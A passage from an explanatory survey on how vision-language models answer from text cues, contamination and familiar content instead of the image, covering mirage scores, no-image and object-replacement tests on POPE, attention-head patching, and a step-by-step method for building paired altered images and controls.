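A model can also be familiar with a particular benchmark, which is broader than having seen one item but narrower than knowing a whole kind of thing. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained language models on reworded versions of some of a benchmark's questions. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on other questions from the same benchmark, but most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Training on questions about related topics produced no such gain. If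 vision-language models behave the same way, replacing the leaked items with new ones in the same style would not remove all the advantage.

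## Questions answered with the image removed or the object replaced

Park and colleagues removed images to detect contamination, but the same test can also measure how much a benchmark depends on its images. A model that answers correctly without the image may have memorized the item, know the subject well, or have found a clue in the wording. The test doesn't distinguish between these causes, but any of them can raise a score without the model using the image.

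### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. They did not tell the models when an image was missing, and the models often answered as though they had received one. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people. The researchers call this a mirage, and they define the mirage score as follows:

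mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Across the six benchmarks, the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks toward the upper end.

The paper also gives enough detail to calculate the scores of three models on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions with four options, while MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have questions with up to five. The last column subtracts the score expected from guessing, taken as 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, from both accuracies before dividing.

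| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
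| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

All nine no-image accuracies are well above guessing, so the text of these benchmarks reveals a good deal about the answers. But correcting for guessing lowers every score considerably, and it matters even more for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. On such questions, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%, even though it got no help from the text.

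Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. That would require every mirage score to be above 50%, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's are not. The model's scores average about 50% on these three benchmarks, so they would need to average about 90% on the other three to reach 70% overall. The counts may come from a different run than the headline averages.

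A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. A doctor could guess many diagnoses from a case history and still examine the scan. The researchers accept this and do not claim that models never use images.

### How the test's format affects the result

A model's accuracy without the image also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some of those questions.

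A model may work differently when it assumes an image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that a model can produce a mirage, an answer about an image it wasn't given, in two ways. It can answer from clues in the text, or it can form an internal representation of the missing image and answer from that. The researchers looked for cases in which a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. On VQA-RAD, 98% of these cases involved questions that GPT-5 mini judged unanswerable from the text, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. These results fit the proposal, which the researchers present as a hypothesis, but a model can give the same answer both times even if it used the image when it had one.

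Some models score poorly without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. These results may differ from those in *Mirage* partly because of the models, but the answer format probably matters too, since scores this low are likely only when random guesses succeed less often than they do on multiple-choice questions.

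### Training on the text of the test

A model can also miss a clue that another model would learn to use. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the images. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and its average was more than 10% above that of radiologists. This result shows that the questions and options contain patterns that predict the answers. It is weak evidence of who reads X-rays best, because the text-only model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions.

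Many benchmarks have no training set, and one that exists may not share all the quirks of the test. In *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore look for patterns in the test itself, using cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions into five equal parts and discard the images.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
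3. Have it answer the questions in the remaining part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one left out.

Each model answers only questions it did not train on, so memorizing individual items during this training cannot raise the score. The model can succeed only by using what it already knew or patterns that recur across the test. Its confidence in the correct answer to a held-out question is that question's bias score, which identifies the items that are easiest to answer without the image.

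On CV-Bench, a benchmark about counting and spatial relations, guessing scores 33.3% and always choosing the most common answer scores 43.1%. Without images, the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.1% before this training and 73.4% after it. An ordinary no-image test would therefore have revealed little wrong with CV-Bench. One pattern was that "keyboard" and "clothes" were the correct answer every time they appeared as options in questions about depth.

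The 73.4% is what a model could score if it learned these patterns, not an estimate of how much existing models gain from them. A model can learn them by training on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as those in VSI-Bench, a video benchmark about indoor spaces. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the gain could have come from the text rather than from better spatial understanding.

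### Removing questions that need no image

Brown and colleagues then removed the VSI-Bench questions with the highest bias scores in small batches, recalculating those scores after each batch because removing some questions changes the patterns among the rest. On the reduced benchmark, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 48.7% with the videos and 32.0% without them, a difference of about 17 points, compared with 12.4 on the full benchmark.

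Asadi and colleagues use a blunter rule, B-Clean, which drops a question if any of the models being compared answers it correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table, but lucky guesses account for some of that. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

The rule also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly from the text alone. As in VQA-CP, relying on the text lowers the score, so the 46-point drop does not measure how inflated the original score was. The researchers recommend using the reduced benchmarks only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

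Even those comparisons can be fragile. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full MMMU-Pro but trailed it by 1.1 points, or about five questions, on the 428 questions that remained.

### A benchmark that passes the no-image test

Text-only methods cannot detect a shortcut that begins with the picture, such as recognizing a baseball field and assuming that someone there has a glove. A model could use this kind of inference to answer questions correctly on POPE, a widely used benchmark from 2023, because each question is about whether a named object is present in a photograph.

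*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 benchmarks by replacing each image with an unrelated one from the same benchmark and, separately, by replacing the question. Models needed both the right image and the right question on only four of the benchmarks, including POPE. POPE requires both because it asks questions with the answers "yes" and "no" about the same images.

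Lan and colleagues tested seven open models, most of them from 2025, on 300 POPE questions. Accuracy was 94–98% with the images and 50–57% without them. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models appear to depend heavily on the image.

However, the models tested "without the image" received a black picture. When the researchers repeated the test with "unknown" as a third possible answer, five of the seven models never answered "yes" to a black picture. "No" is a reasonable answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is black, and always answering "no" scores 50% because half the original photographs lack the named object. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would have guessed if they had treated the input as a real photograph. Madaan and colleagues prefer unrelated images because blank ones are unlike anything a model normally receives and may produce unpredictable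 behavior.

### Blacking out or replacing the object

Lan and colleagues next changed only the object named in the question, using questions whose answer was "yes". One program located the object and another traced its outline. The researchers altered each photograph in three ways. In the first version, they blacked out the pixels inside the outline, and in the second, the whole rectangle around the object. In the third, Gemini 3 replaced the object with an unrelated one and left the rest of the scene unchanged. After manual checks, 117 replacements were usable.

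The table shows how often each model said that the original object was present.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
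| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | Not tested |

A blacked-out object keeps its outline, which makes Qwen3-VL-32B's 90% less alarming than it looks. A black shape with four legs and a tail is still good evidence of a dog, and many people would answer "yes" too. The smallest Qwen model said "yes" less often than the larger ones, and so did best by this measure, perhaps because it was worse at recognizing silhouettes.

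Blacking out the rectangle removes the outline, but the object could be behind the rectangle, and the rest of the scene may make that likely. How much the surroundings matter also depends on the benchmark. When the researchers blacked out the rectangle on MME, Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers fell from 83% to 28%, a much larger drop than on POPE.

Replacing the object gives the clearest evidence because something else is visible in its place, which changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 35% of the time. With only 117 images, the standard error is about 4 points, so the differences among the Qwen models and InternVL3-8B are too small to rank them. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model in the table, did clearly worse.

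A general tendency to answer "yes" cannot explain these errors. When the test offered "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly reported only 3% of the objects that were absent from unedited photographs, while Gemma 3 12B reported 12% and LLaVA-1.5-7B reported 4%. All three were far more likely to report an absent object if the photograph had originally contained it.

The most likely reason is that the rest of the scene still suggested the object. This is reliance on familiar combinations, like those Qu and Xie studied. Traces of the original object could also have survived the editing, or the replacement could have resembled it. A matched control would replace the same objects in photographs where they were out of place, such as a baseball glove in a bathroom. If the scene causes the error, models should make it less often in those photographs.

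### Removing three quarters of the visual tokens

Early in their study, Lan and colleagues were surprised to find that deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens before they reached the language model lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B did not decline steadily as more tokens were deleted, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

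This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it sounds. Random deletion removes tokens from across the image but rarely removes all of an object's tokens. If an object covers 10 tokens, the chance of losing all 10 is about 6% (0.75¹⁰). A surviving token may also carry information about its neighbors because of the mixing in the encoder described earlier. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their measurements support it. In the encoder's last layers, tokens from different parts of an image became almost as similar as tokens from the same part.

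They argue that changing the photograph itself, before any mixing, leads to qualitatively similar results, but the size of the effect is very different. Blacking out three quarters of the photograph lowered accuracy from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 94% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, about six times the loss from deleting the same share of tokens. As in the rotation tests, accuracy understates the damage. With "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-4B recognized 93% of the objects present in the full photographs and 59% in the mostly black ones, though it still correctly rejected 97% of the absent objects.

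The token experiment therefore mainly shows that POPE doesn't require a detailed picture. A model sped up by discarding visual tokens could keep its POPE score and still lose details that matter in other tasks.

### Decision margins

A yes-or-no answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. To measure this, Lan and colleagues calculated the decision margin from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

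Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive margin favors "yes", and a margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely. These averages are for questions whose original answer was "yes".

| Image | Average margin | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 93% |
| Object blacked out | 2.20 | 77% |
| Rectangle blacked out | 1.14 | 61% |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 60% |
| Black picture | −0.14 | 47% |

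A margin of 4.56 corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favor of "yes", and a margin of 2.20 to about 9 to 1. The model would normally answer "yes" at both margins, so accuracy would not reflect this tenfold change in odds. Blacking out the object lowered the margin in 86% of cases, and by more than 1 in 62%.

The margins clearly show that the object's pixels contributed to the answer, but its silhouette and surroundings were often enough for the model to favor "yes". When another object replaced it, the average margin was still well above that for a black picture, which suggests that the rest of the photograph still pushed the model toward "yes".

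The paper does not name the model behind these figures, and they cannot fit every model equally well. After the replacement, the median margin was 0.94, so "yes" was the more likely answer in over half the cases. But Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to only 35% of the replaced images, so its median margin must have been negative.

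## What the experiments share and where they differ

Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a photograph and kept the question, whereas Alam kept the image and reversed a rule. In both experiments, models often gave the answer that would be right in the usual case, but not necessarily for the same reason. The table compares the main experiment from each of the last eight sections.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Did the correct answer change? | Other explanations that remain |
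|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues: animals, logos, flags | One element of a familiar thing | The rest of the picture and the question | Yes | Poor counting |
| Sun and colleagues: illusions | Whether two things really differ | The surrounding pattern and the questions | Yes | Weak perception, since accuracy on the controls fell too |
| *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*: rotation | The kind of content | The question and the transformation | No | Less color and texture to compare; the wording of the question |
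| *VLMs Need Words*: matching | Whether the items have names | The matching task | No | Squiggles and invented faces may be harder to tell apart |
| Hou and colleagues: diagrams | Whether arrows join related things | The drawing style and the questions | No, but the diagrams differed | Less crowded layouts |
| Alam: board games | The winning rule | The image | Yes | Little, though most of the effect is not visual |
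| Park and colleagues: contamination | The detail that decides the answer | The question, the options and the outlines of the scene | Yes | General damage from repeated training; unusual scenes |
| Lan and colleagues: replaced objects | The object named in the question | The question and the rest of the scene | Yes | Traces of the original object; replacements that resemble it |

In five of the eight experiments, the change reverses the correct answer, so researchers can check whether the model's wrong answers are the familiar ones. The rotation, matching and diagram experiments rely mainly on differences in accuracy.

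The experiments also differ in what is familiar. It is a kind of thing in Vo and colleagues' work, a particular test item in Park and colleagues', an object's usual surroundings in Lan and colleagues', and mostly the meaning of "winner" in Alam's.

The sizes of the gaps are not comparable. Accuracy fell by 42.1 points in CounterCount, where guessing would score 25%, and by 14.6 points in VLM-Fix, where guessing would score 50%. But the models in VLM-Fix scored only 67.1% under the usual rules, so the smaller drop removed most of their advantage over guessing.

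The experiments found different effects of model size. On VLMBias, larger versions of Pixtral (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL (2025) tended to do worse than smaller ones and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered images in every open family except Gemma 3. In Hou and colleagues' synthetic diagrams, models recognized relations better when arrows connected related things, by 18.1 points for Llama 3.2 11B but only 3.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Larger models usually store more knowledge about the subject and detect more visual detail, so the effect of size may depend on which matters more in the task.

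### Four explanations of a drop

A fall in accuracy on altered or unfamiliar content can have at least four causes, and several can operate at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Design that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on familiar content | Errors cluster on the familiar answer, and become rarer when the subject is harder to recognize | A matched control without the familiar subject |
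| Weaker perception of the altered image | Accuracy falls about as much on the matched control | The same control, or one image with two different questions |
| Trouble with an unusual instruction | Accuracy depends on the wording, even when the image stays the same | The same task in neutral words, or with worked examples |
| A harder item | The drop remains when the familiar cue is gone | A neutral version that needs the same steps, with a test on people |

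Frequent familiar answers do not establish the first explanation on their own, because a model that overlooks a fifth leg also answers "four". VI-Probe helps test this explanation with matched controls that lack the illusion pattern. On altered images, GPT-5 (2025) was 47.8 points less accurate with the pattern than without it. Claude Opus 4.1 was 21.6 points less accurate with the pattern, while Qwen3-VL-8B was 3.9 points more accurate. The familiar pattern can therefore explain much of GPT-5's failure but not Qwen3-VL-8B's.

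Alzahrani and colleagues studied the same problem by blurring everything in the image except the parts to be counted. This makes an animal harder to recognize without making its legs easier to see. Across 16 models, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points and familiar answers fell by 4.8 points. This supports the idea that the models rely on familiar content, although the effect is small. The sharp parts may still have revealed the subject, since a leg can be enough to identify a bird. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the subject from the picture.

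A model's answer can depend on both recognizing a familiar figure and using what the image shows. Watanabe drew the "rotating snakes" figure, a still image that seems to turn, and made a version in which the apparent direction should reverse. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning on, named a direction, it was the predicted one 99% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 named the same direction for both versions. Both models also reported rotation at least 92% of the time in a control image that people do not see moving. Sonnet could therefore have reported movement because it recognized the figure, but it must have used the image to choose the direction.

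To test whether the models had trouble with the instructions, Alam asked about the boards directly, without mentioning winners or losers, such as which player had fewer pieces. Average accuracy was 71.0% on questions that matched the usual rules and 68.8% on those that matched the inverse rules, so the models could find the relevant player about equally well in both cases. This result and the neutral tags, which nearly closed the gap in VLM-Fix, make it unlikely that harder items explain its results.

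The rotation experiment is much more exposed to this objection, since rewording the question raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on printed letters by almost 38 points.

A new instruction can also shift a model's answers without improving its vision. When Sun and colleagues told 15 models to ignore prior knowledge, only three, all from the Qwen2.5-VL family, improved on both original and altered size illusions. The other 12 improved on the altered images but got worse on the originals. An evaluator who tested only altered images would mistake some of that shift for better vision.

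Difficulty and familiarity are hard to separate completely because models are more likely to give the familiar answer when an image is difficult. In CounterCount, models were 20% accurate on altered bugs and gave the familiar count 73% of the time. On altered houses and other buildings, they were 82% accurate and gave the familiar count 9% of the time. Bugs have many thin legs, which are hard to count, but models have also learned how many legs a bug usually has. People had little trouble with the images overall, so the difficulty comes mainly from the models' limitations.

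### Whether the familiar answer is a rational guess

Relying on prior knowledge can be the best policy when an image is uncertain. Suppose one dog in a million has five legs, and what the model sees is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the image by the strength of the evidence:

1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1/1,000

The odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favor of four legs, so "four" is right about 99.9% of the time. The evidence would have to favor five legs by more than a million to one before "five" became the better guess.

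The calculation is sensitive to how common five-legged dogs are among the images the model receives. The next table gives the probability that a dog has five legs after the model sees its image.

| Share of dogs with five legs | Evidence of 20 to 1 | Evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |

Vo and colleagues' leg classifier was about 95% accurate. If it was equally accurate on normal and altered animals, its output provided evidence of roughly 20 to 1. A model with evidence that strong for a fifth leg would be right to answer "four" in ordinary use, where extra legs are rare, and "five" in a test where half the animals have one. The model has no direct indication of which situation it is in.

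The main reply to this defense is that the question is about what this image shows, not how many legs dogs usually have. The relevant odds are for the pictures people ask about, which include drawings, edited photographs and images chosen because something looks wrong. Five-legged dogs are surely more common among these than among living dogs. If a user wants to find exceptions, such as a missing part in a product, a model that always gives the normal answer is useless even if it is nearly always right.

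The defense also fails when the detail is plainly visible. A clear photograph of a four-legged dog almost never looks like one of a five-legged dog, so a clear view can outweigh even odds of a million to one against a fifth leg. In Vo and colleagues' test, people gave the usual number of legs much more often after a glimpse than after two seconds, which is consistent with the Bayesian argument.

Alzahrani and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether models weigh the odds sensibly. They warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them, "Count only what you actually see." A model that weighs the odds sensibly should then expect a much larger share of unusual counts. In the table, raising that share from one in a million to one in 100 changes the best guess when the evidence favors the unusual count by 1,000 to 1. But the warning raised the models' average accuracy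 on altered images by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it.

Either the models had much weaker evidence than people did, which would be a fault of perception, or they did not adjust the odds enough, which would be a fault in the reasoning that the defense attributes to them. The Bayesian argument explains why a model might fall back on "four", but that answer is still wrong about the picture.

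### Recolored objects and two questions

The experiments on altered animals and illusions suggest that models often answer from memory when it conflicts with an image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found almost the opposite with color. They showed models photographs of everyday objects in the wrong colors, such as a blue strawberry. For each image, they asked for the color shown ("What color is this strawberry here?") and for the object's usual color, which requires prior knowledge ("What color is a strawberry usually?").

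The tests covered five small open models from 2024 and 2025. When asked about an object's color "here", all five were right at least 86% of the time on the recolored images. When asked about its usual color, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, mostly because they gave the color in the picture. They answered the same question correctly more than 91% of the time when the object had its normal color.

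Some of those errors may come from the instruction. Only the recolored images test whether a model takes account of the word "usually". When the strawberry in the image is red, "red" is the correct answer both to what color it is and to what color strawberries usually are, so high accuracy on the original images doesn't show that the model takes account of the word.

To find out how the models choose between the two answers, Lietzow and colleagues looked at attention heads. A language model has many of these in each layer. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the model's internal state. The researchers used a method called activation patching:

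1. Run the model on the same recolored image with each question, and save every head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer.
2. Copy one head's output from one run into the other.
3. Measure how far this moves the model toward the answer from the first run.

The measure is a restoration score:

R = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the model's score for the usual color minus its score for the color shown. "Source" is the run that supplied the head's output, "target" is the run that received it, and "patched" is the target run after the change. A restoration score of 0 means the head had no effect, and 1 means it moved the model's score difference to that of the source run.

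Most heads scored close to zero, but a few had a large effect, mainly in the second half of the network. The researchers then removed all the heads that promoted the switch by setting their outputs to zero at the last token. They used only images for which the model had originally answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Images used, of 467 | Heads removed | Changed answers about the usual color | Changed answers about the color shown |
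|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models usually gave the color in the picture even when the question asked for the usual one. Removing the heads that worked against the switch had much less effect, changing at most 19.2% of the answers about the usual color. The large effect therefore depends on which heads are removed.

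The attention heads seem to have two functions. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, many heads gave less weight to the image when the question asked about an object's usual color. A few heads in late layers added information about the answer itself, which the researchers could read with the Logit Lens. The PaliGemma heads gave the image about the same weight whether or not the question asked about the usual color, so those models must switch between answers in another way.

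Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that answering from memory requires actively overriding it. The removal experiment supports this for the heads they chose, but they chose those heads by comparing the two questions, so the heads may carry the instruction to give the usual color rather than the knowledge of what that color is.

A second experiment makes the asymmetry less clear. The researchers asked the same question about original and recolored images, which should identify the heads that carry the color shown. Removing those heads changed 40.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers about the color shown and 1.4% of its answers about the usual color. In LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the removal also affected answers about the color shown more, while in both PaliGemma models it affected answers about the usual color more. The researchers stress that even 40.6% is well below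 the 68% to 96% in the main experiment. But in three of the five models, answers from vision also depended on particular heads, and removing those heads left answers from memory largely unchanged.

The main result extends beyond color. On a small set of odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, five models were tested with the corresponding heads removed. This changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of each model's answers from memory and between 3.7% and 14.3% of its answers from vision. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models, though each had only 17 to 33 usable images.

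These findings can be consistent with VLMBias because the tasks differ in how clearly the image shows the relevant feature. A strawberry's color fills most of the visual tokens that cover it, whereas an extra leg occupies only a few tokens and has to be distinguished from the other legs. A model could therefore follow the image on color even when the question asks for memory, yet fall back on memory when asked to count the legs in the image. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave less attention to the parts they were supposed to count when they answered with the familiar number, and that increasing this attention made such answers less common.

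A model can therefore default to what it sees or what it remembers, depending on the property and the question. Researchers could test the connection directly by using Lietzow and colleagues' method to remove the same heads while a model counts the legs of an altered animal. If the familiar "four" depends on the same heads as the usual color of a strawberry, the model should give that answer less often.

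## How to test for reliance on familiar images

Removing attention heads requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. An evaluator who can only send images and read the answers can still test for reliance on familiar content, in seven steps:

1. State the skill and the steps it takes.
2. Confirm that the model can do the task on unaltered images.
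3. Make two altered versions of each image, one with an answer-reversing change and one with an answer-preserving change.
4. Add matched controls, which have the same visual change without the familiar content.
5. Have people answer the questions about the altered images.
6. Put each question to the model several times, in separate conversations.
7. Score the original and altered images as pairs.

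### Stating the skill and checking the originals

Suppose the skill is counting the arms of a starfish. The steps are to find the animal, tell its arms apart and count them. Knowing that most starfish have five arms is not one of the steps, so a model that answers from that knowledge is using a shortcut. Writing the steps down also helps to rule out image edits that change the skill being tested. Adding a sixth arm keeps the steps the same, but hiding an arm under a rock requires the model to infer something it can't see.

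An evaluator can ask the model to describe each image before it answers, to find out which step goes wrong. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tried this on 209 visual puzzles and had another model compare each description with a human-verified one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025, solved 69% of the puzzles it had described adequately and about 23% of the others. For Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, the figures were 91% and 90%, though the second is based on only 30 puzzles. A poor description from a strong model is therefore little evidence that it failed to use the picture.

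If a model does badly on the original images, as the models in PriVE-Bench did on brain scans, its errors on the altered images are hard to interpret. Dropping every pair whose original the model gets wrong can create a gap by chance when there is only one answer per image. For example, a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the originals right. If the evaluator keeps only those pairs, the model scores 100% on the originals and still 25% on the altered images, an apparent familiarity gap of 75 points even though it never used the images. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of runs to choose which subjects to keep and another to measure accuracy.

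### Building pairs and controls

For the starfish, a full set of images could look like this:

| Image | Correct answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish with five arms | 5 | Original |
| The same starfish with six arms | 6 | Answer-reversing change |
| The original with a shell added beside the starfish | 5 | Answer-preserving change |
| Disc with five plain bars around it | 5 | Control for the original |
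| The same disc with six bars | 6 | Control for the altered image |

Half of the answer-reversing edits should remove an arm instead of adding one. As with the flags in VLMBias, a model can't reach the familiar answer on those images by overlooking something.

Each edit that changes the correct answer should be paired with an edit of about the same size that doesn't. The second edit shows how often the model changes its answer for no good reason. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared edits of equal size in this way. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the edits that changed the correct answer and 2% of those that didn't. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%. An evaluator who saw only the 81% would overestimate how closely GPT-5-mini follows the detail that determines the answer.

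Image-editing tools can now make such pairs cheaply. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes using one to make training images, at a cost of about 643 yuan for 4,396 edited pictures. Its instructions for planning the edits would also suit a test. Each edit must change only one object or attribute, make the new answer clearly right and the old one clearly wrong, and not depend on details too small to see.

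The ordinary pictures should come from the same image generator as the altered ones, as they did in CounterCount and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The control uses bars around a disc because a plain five-pointed star would be familiar too. The bars should match the starfish's arms in size, spacing and contrast. If they are much easier to see, testers will underestimate how many of the model's errors come from poor perception.

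### Why matching by category is weaker

Making pairs takes a lot of work, and some benchmarks instead compare two separately written sets of items. VRIQ has 788 abstract puzzles made from geometric shapes and 603 natural ones showing everyday objects and scenes. Both sets cover the same five kinds of puzzle, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out, but no abstract puzzle has a natural counterpart.

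| | Abstract puzzles | Natural puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models outside the 2026 frontier group | 26.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| People | 90.3% | 97.7% |

The large gaps in the first three rows may partly reflect difficulty rather than familiarity, because people also did better on the natural puzzles, which may be easier. Subtracting the human difference of 7.4 points would not correct for this, because people had little room to improve on the natural set. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the two sets are not a controlled comparison.

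GPT-5.6 Sol reverses the usual pattern, mostly because of the figure-rotation puzzles. It scored 84.8% on the abstract ones and 35.1% on the natural ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 76.8% and 74.2%. A program generated the abstract rotation puzzles and the researchers wrote the natural ones, so the two sets could differ in the angles, the wrong options or the clarity of the drawings. Pairing each natural puzzle with an abstract one that has the same angle and wrong options would rule out those explanations. It would also let the evaluator see which puzzles the model solved in only one form.

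### Having people check the altered images

Human checks can remove more than half of a test's items. Kelly and colleagues started *Humanity's First Exam* with 315 groups of related questions and had four people try the original question in each group. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three people answered correctly. An audit removed another 115 for problems such as ambiguous images, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task, which left 136 groups (43%).

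Those people did not try the variants, which make up three quarters of the final benchmark. In a test of familiarity, the altered images most need checking, because an image generator may have drawn the usual version despite the instruction. Wang and colleagues had to reject many of their generated images. They consider this consistent with a bias toward familiar features, though some of the rejected images were only unclear.

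The people who check the images should not know what was edited, since someone who expects six arms may see six. They also need enough time to look. In Vo and colleagues' study, participants who had a fifth of a second got only half of the altered animals right. Individual answers are more useful than a majority vote, which can hide an image that confuses a third of the participants.

### Repeating the questions

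A model's answer can change even when the change to an image is irrelevant to the question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted photographs sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, moving the pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. They turned off sampling, the random choice among likely tokens, so that answers would not vary by chance.

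| Model | Single shifts that changed the answer | Images for which at least one of eight shifts did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Eight shifts affected 17% of the images. If each shift had an independent 6% chance of affecting any image, the figure would be about 39% (1 − 0.94⁸), so the instability is concentrated in particular images. It also varies by task. On another benchmark, shifts affected 31% of counting questions and 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Counting is the main task in VLMBias and CounterCount, so a few changed answers after an edit are weak evidence in tests like those.

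Asking each question several times reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

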